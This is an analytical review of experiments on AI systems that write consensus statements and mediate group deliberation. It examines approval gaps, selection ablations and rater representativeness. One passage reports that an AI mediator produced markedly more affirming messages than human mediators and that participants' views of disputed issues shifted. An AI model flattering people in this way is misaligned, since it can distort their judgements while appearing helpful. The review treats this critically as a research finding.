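Experiments with AI facilitators also show that people can like a process that doesn't achieve what its organisers wanted. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charities. Participants clearly preferred having an AI facilitator to having none, though they didn't know which kind they had. However, the facilitators did not significantly increase consensus.

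*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared AI and human mediators who prepared people for a negotiation, and found a possible drawback of being agreeable. The two produced broadly similar results on short-term questionnaires, but 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. On average, participants who talked to the AI came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important (+0.20), while those who talked to a person came to see them as less important (−0.36). The study doesn't establish that the affirmation caused the difference, but the pattern would be a problem for any system judged only by how much people liked it.

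The available evidence only partly answers Sætra's question about relationships. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This is some evidence of understanding, but it is self-reported, and participants weren't asked to show that they could explain an opponent's position. The researchers accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy of a face-to-face meeting, and they say that whether an agreement needs these to last is an open empirical question.

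AI-written statements can be part of a meeting rather than a replacement for it. *Beyond Moderation* describes an experiment in which participants talked to each other in rounds. Between rounds, they voted on AI-written consensus statements, and the AI suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among those who had started with the most extreme views.

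## Do people whose opinions were not used approve as much?

Almost everyone who preferred the AI's statements in these experiments had supplied an opinion that the AI used. In the closest test of outsiders' approval, people agreed less with a statement when the system had ignored their opinion, by up to half a point on a seven-point scale. In other studies, outsiders judged the quality of the statements or rated a slate of five statements instead of one.

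### Group members the system ignored

When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out one or two of a group's five opinions, all five members rated how much they agreed with the resulting statement and, separately, how well it was written. The instructions described a high-quality statement as clear, coherent and well justified, whether or not the rater agreed with it.

The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that the system won high ratings by writing sensible, inoffensive statements that nearly anyone would accept, without needing the group's opinions. If that were the explanation, people whose opinions were left out would approve of the statements as much as people whose opinions were used.

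For each statement, they subtracted the median rating of the ignored members from the median rating of the others, then averaged the differences.

| Rating | Average gap, in points out of seven | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.73 |
| Quality | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

Members whose opinions were not used thought the statements were about as well written as the other members did, but they agreed with the statements less. Bakker and colleagues tested whether the agreement gap was larger than the quality gap, and it was (p = 0.0036). They needed this test because two gaps can be the same size even if only one is statistically significant.

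We would expect this pattern from a system that tailors its statements to particular people. In the speed-limit example, a system without access to the opinion about air pollution could have written an equally clear paragraph, but it would have been less likely to mention pollution.

The 0.47 gap may overstate the tailoring, because it compares the median of three or four people's ratings with the rating of one person or the midpoint of two. Suppose 80% of people rate a statement 6 and 20% rate it 3, whether or not the system used their opinions. An ignored member's rating would average 5.4, while the median of three or four other members would average about 5.7, because one low rating barely affects it. That would create a gap of 0.3 without any tailoring. The small quality gap suggests that the real distortion was smaller, but this isn't conclusive, because agreement ratings were probably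 more lopsided than quality ratings. Comparing means instead of medians would avoid the problem.

The average also hides variation between questions. About half of the rounds contained no disagreement, and ignoring one of five similar opinions probably changes little. If the gap was zero in those rounds, it averaged about 0.9 points in the others.

### Why small groups make outsiders look worse

How far a group's approval overstates everyone else's depends on how many people contribute. Suppose each opinion is a point on a line, the opinions have variance $\sigma^2$, and the system places its statement at the average of $n$ randomly chosen contributors. The expected squared distance between a person and the statement is

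$$\text{contributor: }\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\qquad\qquad\text{outsider: }\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

With four contributors, the outsider's figure is 67% larger than the contributor's, because each contributor pulls the average towards their own view. With 100 contributors, it is only 2% larger. If a system draws on a large random sample, outsiders should therefore approve of its statements nearly as much as contributors do. But a large sample doesn't help if the contributors differ from the public, for example because they are younger or more interested in politics.

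Even unanimous approval in a small group is weak evidence of public approval. Bakker and colleagues found that in 40.8% of the rounds that began with disagreement, at least one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from every group member. If five randomly chosen outsiders all agreed with a statement, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that more than 55% of the public agrees with it. Agreement among five contributors is weaker evidence, because the system wrote the statement for them and because a round counts toward the 40.8% if any one of several statements succeeded.

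The gap in approval between group members and outsiders has less effect on comparisons between AI and human writers. The lay mediators who lost to the Habermas Machine by 56% to 44% also wrote for the members of one group, so outsiders would probably have liked their statements less too. Outsiders might still prefer the AI's statements by a similar margin. The margin would shrink if the AI won by tailoring its statements more closely to the group, and could grow if it won by writing more clearly.

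### Outside judges of quality

Tessler and colleagues had 155 people from outside the groups judge statements by the Habermas Machine and by human mediators. Five people judged each statement on nine qualities. The table gives the coefficients from the study's statistical model. A positive coefficient means that people found more of that quality in the AI's statements than in the mediators'.

| Quality | AI compared with human mediators | p-value |
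|---|---|---|
| Clear and informative | +0.45 | 0.001 |
| Illogical | −0.26 | 0.022 |
| Represents the writer's own opinion | −0.23 | 0.028 |
| Captures the majority's view | +0.23 | 0.037 |
| Gives a fair summary of the opinions | No significant difference | |
| Includes the minority's view | No significant difference | |
| Is polarising | No significant difference | |

The result for clarity and information is the most secure. Nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even when there are no real differences. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by nine, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Only the first result in the table passes. The correction is strict, especially if the qualities overlap, so the next three results are still suggestive.

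The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the AI and the mediators were equally fair. The standard errors for the first four results were between 0.10 and 0.14. If the other standard errors were similar, a real difference of 0.2 would have gone undetected more than half the time.

The one-page summary published with the *Science* article claims more than these results support. It reports that outside judges gave higher ratings for "perceived fairness", although the judges saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions. The closest supporting result is that the AI's statements seemed less like one writer's personal opinion, but a statement can be neutral in that sense and still leave out the minority's views.

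Tessler and colleagues also measured the minority's influence without judges, using a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question. In the main experiments, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as the minority's average share of the group. The weight rose to 0.36 after members criticised the drafts. The outside judges saw statements from the mediator experiment, which had no critique stage, so they might have rated the minority's place in revised statements more favourably. But a statement's position on the scale doesn't show whether it mentions the minority's reasons.

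The judges didn't say whether they agreed with the statements. Someone can find a paragraph clear, logical and faithful to the majority while rejecting everything in it. The ignored members in the earlier experiment showed a milder form of this, rating the writing about as highly as everyone else did but agreeing with the statements less.

Better statements also didn't win more support in the classroom experiment by Ravi and colleagues. Statements from students who could hear people's reasons scored higher on overall quality (0.46 compared with 0.35, p = 0.053), but statements from the other students matched them in predicted support. This is weaker evidence, because the difference in quality narrowly missed significance and a model supplied the approval ratings.

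Asking the 155 judges one more question, whether they agreed with each statement, would have allowed a direct comparison with the contributors. If agreement ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 160 independent ratings from each group would be enough to detect a gap of 0.47 points 80% of the time. Ratings of the same statement aren't independent, so a real study would need more ratings, but it wouldn't have to be very large.

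Bakker and colleagues criticised earlier research on summarising opinions for relying on outsiders, who can only say whether a summary makes sense given the opinions. They thought the people who wrote the opinions should judge the summary. But when a statement is meant for the public, outsiders' agreement matters too.

### Outsiders who first gave their own opinion

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to measuring outsiders' own reactions. The researchers collected opinions from 300 people in the US on each of ten questions and had five language models write 750 summaries. They recruited 4,500 other people, who each wrote an opinion on one of the questions before rating a summary of the original opinions. The new participants rated how well the summary represented their own opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making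 policy.

This design can show whether outsiders recognise their views in a text, but it doesn't measure endorsement, since an opponent of a policy might consider a balanced summary very suitable for policymakers. The contributors didn't rate the summaries, so the study can't show how much less outsiders approve than contributors do. It also didn't test consensus search, because the models' summaries weren't chosen for their predicted approval.

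The paper concludes that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views, but this finding depends on a model's judgement. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on the human ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best AI judge. Its ranking of the five original models by how well they represented people correlated with the human ranking at 0.60. A random ordering would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The finding about minorities is plausible, but it needs confirmation from people who hold minority views.

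### A new sample for five statements

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked their new sample of 100 US residents to directly rate the five statements about abortion and five from a comparison slate, with all ten statements in random order. Participants rated how well each statement captured their view, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), with "well" (3) at the midpoint.

Each statement is meant for a fifth of the public, so the researchers assigned 20 participants to each, using the assignment $\omega$ that gave the highest average rating:

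$$\max_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}u_i\big(\omega(i)\big)\qquad\text{with 20 people assigned to each statement}$$

Here $\omega(i)$ is the statement assigned to person $i$, and $u_i$ is the rating that person gave it. The average rating was 5.31, between "excellently" and "exceptionally".

This method makes any set of statements look more popular than it is, because it uses people's ratings to decide which of those ratings to count. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74. If participants had ignored the text and chosen each rating at random, with all seven levels equally likely, each statement would average 3, but the highest of each person's five ratings would average about 5.3. Requiring 20 people per statement would lower that figure only slightly, because people's favourites would be spread almost evenly across the statements.

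Real participants didn't answer at random. Three of the five statements were very similar and received similar ratings, so most people had fewer than five distinct options. When someone says that a statement captures their view exceptionally well, that is also evidence that the slate represents them.

### Was the slate better than a simple one?

The matching raises the scores of both slates, so comparing them is more informative than either score alone. To make the comparison slate, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o the written answers of all 100 contributors and asked it for five statements. Both slates were therefore written by AI from the same people's opinions, but the comparison slate did not use the step-by-step procedure for finding groups and predicting their ratings.

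| Rating of assigned statement | Full procedure | Direct request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| "Well" or "very well" | 15 people | 19 people |
| Less than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |

The full procedure did slightly better at every level, but Fish and colleagues report no significance test, and the difference of 0.16 is probably too small to be reliable. The counts in the table imply standard deviations of roughly 0.9 and 1.1. If each person's two ratings had a correlation between 0 and 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 0.10 to 0.15. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the correlation were about 0.7 or higher. This calculation ignores the matching, which adds further uncertainty. The researchers published the participants'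 responses, so anyone could check the result by repeatedly resampling the participants and redoing the matching.

The study also tested only one slate from each method, which leaves a doubt that more participants wouldn't remove. Language models give different answers when asked again, so a second slate from either method might have scored 0.16 higher or lower. To compare the methods rather than these two slates, researchers would need to generate several slates with each.

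The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the baseline. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "five different beliefs that people from the US might have about abortion", but didn't ask for a slate that represented public opinion proportionally. It wrote two broadly pro-choice statements, one that would allow abortion up to a certain point in pregnancy, and two that would ban it in most or all cases. About 60 of the 100 contributors most favoured a broadly pro-choice position. If the new sample was similar, the two pro-choice statements could be assigned to only 40 of about 60 such people. The full procedure could repeat itself and wrote three nearly identical pro-choice statements, which could be assigned to all 60.

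But repetition makes sense if the slate is meant to show how common each view is. The researchers' formal standard, balanced justified representation, requires assigning people to statements so that no large group has a shared complaint. With 100 people and five statements, a group has such a complaint if it has at least 20 members who all rated their assigned statements below a certain level and would all rate one other statement at or above that level.

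Fish and colleagues looked for such groups by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the full procedure's slate and nine for the baseline, both well short of 20. This again favours the full procedure, but the check covered only five alternative statements per slate, and a statement that nobody wrote might have attracted 20 people.

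### A statement for each side or one for both

A slate can represent each side well without getting the sides to agree, as the abortion slate shows. It has three statements that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision, one that it should be illegal in most cases, and one that it is acceptable after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger. The 20 people assigned to the anti-abortion statement rated it highly but were very critical of the three pro-choice statements.

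Fish and colleagues chose this goal deliberately and say they weren't looking for a single statement to unite everyone. Their example has two people and a slate of two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both rate a vaguer statement 2.

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to person 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
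| Specific to person 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shared | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers' standard requires the slate to contain the two specific statements. A search for a single consensus statement would choose the shared one, whether it used the mean or the minimum. The researchers argue that specific statements give a better picture of what people think, and that a slate of vague, inoffensive ones would be of little use for showing it.

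Fish and colleagues could use the same ratings to look for agreement between the sides. Every participant rated all ten statements, and the sample was balanced by vote in the 2020 presidential election. They could report each statement's average rating among Biden voters and among Trump voters, without assigning anyone to a favourite. The lower average would show how well the statement did with the less satisfied side.

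## How much of the gain comes from predicting approval?

A model that writes well might beat human writers with its first draft, so a high win rate doesn't show that the approval predictor helped. The right ablation changes only the selection step. People judge two candidates from the same model, one chosen by predicted approval and one at random, without knowing which is which. Two studies report effect sizes from such ablations. Selection helped in both, but probably accounted for less than half of the total improvement.

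### What selection can add

Selection gains more when the candidates differ more and when the predictor is better at telling them apart. Suppose the candidates' true group scores have a standard deviation of τ, and predicted and true scores have a correlation of ρ. If both are normally distributed, the candidate with the highest prediction beats a random one by an average of

$$\text{gain}=m_N\,\rho\,\tau$$

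Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum used earlier. The formula gives the six-point gain in the earlier example, which had 16 candidates and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for both true approval and prediction error.

Suppose a better model writes more consistently, so that true approval varies by only 2.5 points. The gain from selection falls to about two points because the differences are smaller and harder to detect. Better writing can therefore make selection much less useful even if the predictor gets no worse.

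Comparing the winner with a random candidate measures the gain from selection but doesn't show what causes it. The predictor might favour clearer statements, which any group would like more. Researchers could test this by giving the predictor a different group's opinions. If selection then helped just as much, the gain would come from better writing rather than from finding agreement within the group. Neither study reports such a test.

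### The 2022 consensus writer

Bakker and colleagues built their system in four versions. The first gave Chinchilla a plain prompt, and the second added three worked examples to the prompt. The third replaced the examples with fine-tuning (further training) on statements that earlier participants had rated as well written. The fourth, the full system, added selection by mean predicted approval. Each version supplied two statements per question, which 530 people rated on familiar topics and 267 on new ones.

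The table shows how much each step raised agreement, as a coefficient from the study's statistical model.

| Step | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Fine-tuning in place of examples | 0.40 (p < 0.001) | 0.35 (p < 0.001) |
| Selection by predicted approval | 0.12 (p = 0.011) | 0.26 (p = 0.0002) |

The coefficients are differences in log odds. If 60% of people at least somewhat agreed with an unselected statement, a coefficient of 0.12 would mean about 63% agreement, and 0.26 would mean about 66%. Fine-tuning would raise agreement from the same 60% to 68% or 69%.

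On familiar topics, selection therefore supplied about 23% of the total improvement over the prompt with examples, and on new topics about 43%. The difference between 0.12 and 0.26 could be chance (p ≈ 0.10), and their weighted average is 0.16. There is no sign that selection works only on topics the predictor has seen before.

The effect looks larger as a win rate. Bakker and colleagues describe it as similar in size to their 70-billion-parameter system's advantage over a 1.4-billion-parameter version, a win rate of 59.4%. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The win rate compares ratings averaged over a whole group and leaves out ties, so a small but consistent difference in ratings can decide many comparisons.

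The smaller system, with its own fine-tuning and predictor, beat the large model with worked examples about 75% of the time. Training on people's ratings made up for a fiftyfold difference in size, although the small system learned from statements the large model had written.

The ablation doesn't completely separate writing from prediction. The researchers fine-tuned the final writer on 3,880 statements, and 2,355 of these came from a round in which the predictor had already chosen which candidates people saw. The writer may therefore have learned to produce statements that the predictor scores highly, and any gain from this would be counted as an effect of fine-tuning.

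Selection may also have helped by improving the writing. The full system's statements received more "excellent" ratings for quality than the others, and Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred them. The predictor may have picked better-written statements, or people may have given higher quality ratings to statements they agreed with. Members whose opinions the system did not use agreed less with its statements, which shows that it tailored them to the group. But the model that wrote the statements was also given the opinions, so the tailoring may not have come from the predictor.

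### Winning over the whole group

Selection mattered more when the goal was to satisfy everyone. In rounds that began with disagreement, Bakker and colleagues counted how often at least one of a version's two statements won at least mild agreement from every member. They also counted how many statements divided the group less than the original "We should" claim had.

| Version | Rounds with unanimous support (95% interval) | Statements less divisive than the claim (95% interval) |
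|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 33.8% (28.7 to 39.2) | 54.6% (50.8 to 58.4) |
| Prompt with examples | 31.6% (26.4 to 36.6) | 53.1% (49.4 to 57.2) |
| Fine-tuned, no selection | 31.9% (26.8 to 36.9) | 58.8% (54.9 to 62.6) |
| Fine-tuned, with selection | 40.8% (35.4 to 46.2) | 65.6% (61.9 to 69.3) |

Fine-tuning raised average agreement but not unanimous support, which increased only when the researchers added selection. This may be because better writing makes people who already accept a statement's position like it a little more but doesn't persuade someone who rejects it. Selection can choose a candidate that takes a different position.

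The full system's interval for unanimous support overlaps the other three, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. The interval widths imply about 315 rounds. If separate groups had judged each version, the full system's 8.9-point lead over the version without selection would have a p-value of about 0.02, and its 7-point lead over the plain prompt would have a p-value of about 0.07. The same groups judged every version, so a paired test would probably be more sensitive, but Bakker and colleagues don't report one for these rates. There is fairly good evidence that selection improved on the fine-tuned writer, and weaker evidence that the whole system produced more unanimity than a plain prompt.

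### Does the minimum rule protect the least satisfied member?

In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues varied the welfare function. The system selected the statement with the highest mean predicted rating, the one with the highest product of predicted ratings and the one with the highest minimum predicted rating. The researchers then calculated the same three scores from people's actual ratings. If the rules worked as intended, the statement chosen for each score should have done best on that score.

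None of them did. In the only comparison whose interval excluded chance, statements chosen for the highest mean had a higher minimum than statements chosen for the highest minimum, which is the opposite of the expected result. Three pairs of rules and three scores made nine comparisons, so one odd result is unsurprising.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already raises the lowest rating, so the mean and minimum rules tend to select similar statements. Prediction errors may also have hurt the minimum rule, because the predicted minimum depends on one person's prediction, while the predicted mean averages the errors of five. If the errors are independent and equally large, the predicted minimum is about 1.5 times as noisy as the predicted mean when all five members are equally satisfied, and 2.2 times as noisy when one is clearly the least satisfied. The minimum rule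 also requires comparing different people's predicted scores, which the predictor was never trained to do.

Selection by the mean can help a dissenter without satisfying them, as one example from the study shows. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only one wanted a ban. The version without selection proposed a ban where children are present, which the group rated 4, 6, 2 and 4 out of 7. The full system's statement supported a ban in public places but not in the home, and the group rated it 5, 7, 3 and 7. The mean rose from 4 to 5.5 and the minimum from 2 to 3, but the person who wanted the ban still disagreed.

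Across the main experiments, the full system produced higher minimum ratings than the other versions more often than not, even though it selected by the mean. The results don't show that switching to the minimum rule would further protect the least satisfied member.

This is a problem for a common argument in favour of these systems. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the rule that combines predictions "a transparent lever" for controlling how much weight different perspectives receive. Anyone can inspect the rule, but changing it in this experiment did not measurably produce the intended effect.

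The choice of rule did matter in simulations by Chooi and colleagues, where the Schulze method and plurality voting sometimes picked statements that a coalition could block under the minority veto the researchers proposed. They had ChatGPT write alternatives from the perspectives of many different people, and those alternatives probably varied more than 16 drafts based on the same few opinions. A rule can protect a minority only if some candidates are better for that minority than others. Organisers who want the minimum rule to make a difference may therefore need more varied candidates as well as a better predictor.

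### A random note against the chosen one

De and colleagues tested selection on 40 posts with 20 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant judged 20 posts, choosing between the note the system had selected and a random candidate from the same generator. Participants found the selected note more helpful 61.5% of the time (95% interval 57% to 66%).

The candidates drew on different subsets of the existing notes, so a randomly chosen one could lose because it lacked a useful source. When both notes drew on the same sources, the selected note won 59.1% of the time, with an interval from 50% to 68%. When the sources differed, it won 62.4% of the time (57% to 68%). The width of the same-source interval implies only about 110 choices, or roughly 11 posts. Selection probably helps even when the sources are the same, but the same-source result is also compatible with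 no effect.

The random notes had also not gone through the system's other checks, which reject biased language, speculation, invalid links and excessive length. More candidates failed the link check than any other, at 8%. If a tenth of the random notes would have failed some check, and those notes lost every comparison, the selected notes would have beaten the remaining random notes about 57% of the time. The filters could therefore explain some of the advantage, but probably not all of it.

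A rough calculation can split the system's lead over human writers into a part from selection and a part from AI writing. In the main survey, selected notes beat the best existing human notes 75.2% of the time. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert win rates into distances, that is a lead of 0.96 standard deviations, and the ablation's 61.5% win rate is a lead of 0.41. Selection would then account for about 43% of the total lead, and a random AI note would have beaten the best human note about 65% of the time. Given the ablation's interval, selection's share could be anywhere from a quarter to 60%, even if the two experiments are perfectly comparable.

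The 61.5% counts everyone's choices together, so it can't show whether selection improved approval on both sides or mainly on one.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues ran a larger ablation, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, to measure how much the predictor and fine-tuning each mattered. The results are in the supplement to the *Science* paper, and the main text gives no effect size for either. In the later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the simulated election was "most responsible" for the statements that groups endorsed highly.

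That ranking differs from the one in the 2022 study, where fine-tuning added more. The newer system was trained on data from more people, which may have improved its predictor. But "most responsible" doesn't give the size of the effect, and the simulated election includes both the predictor and the voting rule, so the claim doesn't show how much the predictor contributed on its own.

The predictor's training also seems to matter. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their fine-tuned Chinchilla model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that they only prompted. Tessler, Evans and colleagues attribute the predictor's advantage over an off-the-shelf model mainly to training on people's preferences for this task. Selection may therefore not help as much when the simulated rater is a model without that training.

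In the *Science* paper's 245-person experiment, which withheld critiques from one version of the system, people preferred the statements written with critiques (coefficient 0.34, p about 0.004). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for length. If the coefficient is a difference in log odds, like those in the table above, people would prefer the statement written with critiques about 58% of the time.

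This experiment tests the value of people's input. Both versions of the system generated statements and selected among them, so the result doesn't show whether selection helped. A system with no predictor might benefit just as much from critiques. The result also suggests that an organiser with limited time could gain about as much by letting people respond to a draft as by having a model choose among drafts, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

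### Will better models make selection unnecessary?

Nobody appears to have published an ablation of the approval predictor that uses human raters and a model from 2025 or 2026. De and colleagues tested notes written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Evidence about newer models comes from simulations and other tasks, and it is mixed.

In simulations, Chooi and colleagues had language models write a common-ground statement directly, with no selection afterwards. These statements usually did well under the minority veto. But when the model was poorly matched to the population, they did significantly worse than statements from a procedure that generated many candidates and had randomly chosen voters eliminate their least favourite until one was left. Selection may therefore be most useful when the model represents the population's views poorly.

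Chooi and colleagues also proved that identifying a good statement takes more work than writing one. Let ε be how far a statement may fall short of their standard and still be acceptable. When ε is 0.1, 30 random candidates will include at least one acceptable statement about 95% of the time. Halving ε doubles the number of candidates needed to include an acceptable statement, but roughly quadruples the number needed to identify one reliably in the worst case. Even if a better writer produces more good candidates, the system still has to identify them.

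Blair and Larson varied the number of candidate statements in their Gemma experiment, with Llama rather than people judging the winners. The average score (lower is better) improved from 11.92 with a single statement to 7.67 with the best of five, but hardly any further with up to 50. A prompted version of the Habermas Machine showed no clear improvement with more candidates, scoring 12.20 with one and 12.82 with 50. The prompted model may have predicted poorly, or its simulated election may have favoured qualities that this score doesn't measure.

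Studies of other tasks disagree about whether selection helps stronger models less. *Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection* (2026) covers computer-aided design, where models generate candidate 3D shapes and the system picks one by comparing their geometry. Selection reduced the error by 8% to 10% for two weaker models and by 1% to 3% for two stronger ones, whose randomly chosen candidates were already better.

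The stronger models still had room to improve. For Gemma 3 12B, the best candidate had 35% less error than a random one, and selection achieved about a quarter of that reduction. For the stronger Gemma 4, the best candidate had 31% less error, but selection achieved only about a tenth of that reduction. Gemma 4's candidates were almost as varied, but the method was worse at finding the best one.

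*UCoder* (2025) found the opposite pattern when choosing computer programs to use as training data. On one benchmark, the advantage over random selection grew from 6.7 points for a model with 7 billion parameters to 13.9 points for one with 32 billion. The paper suggests larger models produce more diverse candidates. In both studies, "consensus" means agreement among the candidates, so neither measures how well a model predicts people's approval.

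If better writing has reduced the gain, a new ablation with people would need more choices than the Supernotes test, though it still wouldn't have to be very large. With 400 independent choices, researchers would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. They would need about 780 choices to raise that chance to 80%, and more if the same people judge many pairs.

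## Whom do the raters represent?

Collecting more ratings makes a win rate more precise but doesn't change whose preferences it describes. The people who compared the Habermas Machine's statements with a human mediator's all signed up through a crowdsourcing site, where people take part in studies for pay. Tessler and colleagues also recruited a sample that matched the UK population, but those participants appear never to have judged a mediator's statement.

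### Four ways to find raters

Bakker and colleagues recruited participants through a crowdsourcing site, which gives researchers a convenience sample, meaning whoever is easiest to reach. They accepted only UK residents because the questions concerned British politics, and they acknowledge that this made the participants less diverse and the results harder to generalise. Strictly, the results describe UK residents who do paid studies on that site. Applying them to the public assumes that other people would react to the statements in the same way.

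Researchers can control the mix of people with quotas. Fish and colleagues balanced their new US sample by gender and past vote, and De and colleagues recruited equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning people for their ablation. Quotas on party lean ensure that each side has enough people for researchers to report its results separately. But researchers fill each quota with volunteers, so conservatives who answer online surveys stand in for all conservatives. The overall average from a half-and-half sample also describes only an evenly divided population. If 80% of the left and 60% of the right approve of a statement, overall approval is 70% in such a sample but 74% in a country that is 70% left and 30% right.

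In stratified random selection, organisers divide the population into strata, such as age bands and regions, and invite people drawn at random from each. This method can reach people who would never join a crowdsourcing site, but they can still decline, so the results represent the kind of people who accept such invitations.

Other raters are platform users who chose to start rating. Community Notes raters are the right people to study for predicting whether a note will reach helpful status, because their ratings decide it. Their ratings are weaker evidence of what X's other users think, and weaker still of what the general public thinks.

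### The virtual citizens' assembly

For the assembly, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which runs citizens' assemblies and, as Palomo Hernández notes, campaigns for their wider use in collective decisions. The foundation used stratified random selection to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023.

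Every group discussed the same nine questions, three per session. They covered immigration, the retirement age, the prison population, Brexit, climate change, universal childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet. Citizens' assemblies usually include fact-finding and expert testimony, but this one had only deliberation.

Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups had. They also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and agreement within groups rose. So these three results probably don't depend on peculiarities of crowdsourcing users.

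Because the groups shared their questions, the researchers could also see whether opinions moved the same way across groups. They found some evidence of this for the first five positions in the table.

| Position | Support before | Support after | p-value for the change in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | < 0.001 |
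| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | < 0.05 |
| Reject free childcare for all from birth | 33% | 41% | 0.156 |

Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The analysis was exploratory, and if we divide the usual 0.05 threshold by nine to allow for the nine questions, only the changes on prisons and asylum clearly pass.

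The researchers also checked whether the AI had pushed people in these directions. They found no significant link between how often a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many members moved towards it (coefficient 0.11, p = 0.152). But the standard error of 0.07 gives an interval from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the test doesn't rule out a modest influence.

### What the assembly didn't test

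Tessler and colleagues report in the abstract of the *Science* paper that participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators. They end the abstract by saying that "these findings were replicated" in the assembly, so readers could easily conclude that a representative sample had the same preference.

The methods description suggests otherwise. The assembly followed the same procedure as the main experiments, in which the AI wrote all the group statements. The human mediator experiment was separate and used only crowdsourced participants.

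| Finding | Crowdsourced samples | Representative assembly |
|---|---|---|
| People endorse the AI's statements | Yes | Yes, about as strongly |
| People prefer the revised statement to the first | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement within groups rises | Yes | Yes |
| People prefer the AI's statement to a mediator's | Yes, 56% to 44% | Not tested |
| Agreement doesn't rise if people only read each other's opinions | Yes | Not tested |

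As the last row shows, the assembly had no comparison group without mediation, so its results can't separate the effect of the AI's statements from the effect of spending three hours thinking about politics. In the crowdsourced samples, such a group helped to show that the AI's mediation was raising agreement.

### Propensity weighting

Tessler and colleagues report similar results after correcting the crowdsourced samples with propensity weighting, which gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups. The main text gives no weighted figures, but it cites the part of the supplement on the mediator experiment, so the correction probably applies to the 56% win rate.

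In a common version of the method, researchers combine the convenience sample with a reference sample that represents the population. They then fit a model that estimates the probability $p(x)$ that a person with characteristics $x$ came from the convenience sample. Each person in the convenience sample gets a weight proportional to

$$w(x)=\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose people over 65 make up 5% of the convenience sample and 25% of an equally large reference sample. An older person in the combined samples has a one in six chance of coming from the convenience sample, so older raters get a weight of 5. Younger raters get a weight of about 0.79. If older raters chose the AI's statement 46.5% of the time and younger raters chose it 56.5% of the time, the raw win rate would be 56% and the weighted one 54%.

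The correction makes the result less precise. The mediator experiment had 364 raters, not counting the mediators. With the weights in this example, about 18 older people would account for a quarter of the result, and the result would be about as precise as one from 198 equally weighted raters.

Weighting also can't change who was in each group. If 5% of participants are over 65, about 23% of random groups of five include an older person. If the groups were drawn from a population where 25% are over 65, about 76% of them would. A mediator or an AI writing for those more mixed groups would face a different task, and counting the older participants' existing ratings five times can't show how it would turn out.

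The method also assumes that older people in the sample resemble older people outside it. A 70-year-old who does paid studies online is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age. Giving this person's rating a weight of 5 doesn't correct for that difference.

### Matching demographics without matching opinions

Stratified selection has the same weakness. Suppose half the people in every age band, region and income group support a policy, and supporters accept 6% of invitations while opponents accept 3%. Two thirds of the people who accept will be supporters. The organisers can then match the population perfectly on age, region and income and still have an assembly that is two-thirds in favour.

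The UK assembly didn't match its participants to the public on past vote, although one of its questions was about Brexit. The researchers could check for a mismatch by comparing participants' answers before deliberation with national surveys that asked the same questions. If 39% of the public also supported making entry easier for asylum seekers, that would be better evidence that the assembly was representative on this issue than having the right number of people from each region.

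An unrepresentative mix of opinions among raters directly distorts the level of endorsement, but it distorts a comparison between two texts only if people with different opinions also differ in which text they prefer.

Bakker and colleagues found that their system's advantage over simpler versions was clearest at the top of the agreement scale, where people went from agreeing with a statement to agreeing strongly. They suggest this may be because their participants were too alike, which inflated the baseline level of agreement. If most people already accept a simple statement, a better system has few objectors left to win over, so most of its gains have to come from making agreement stronger.

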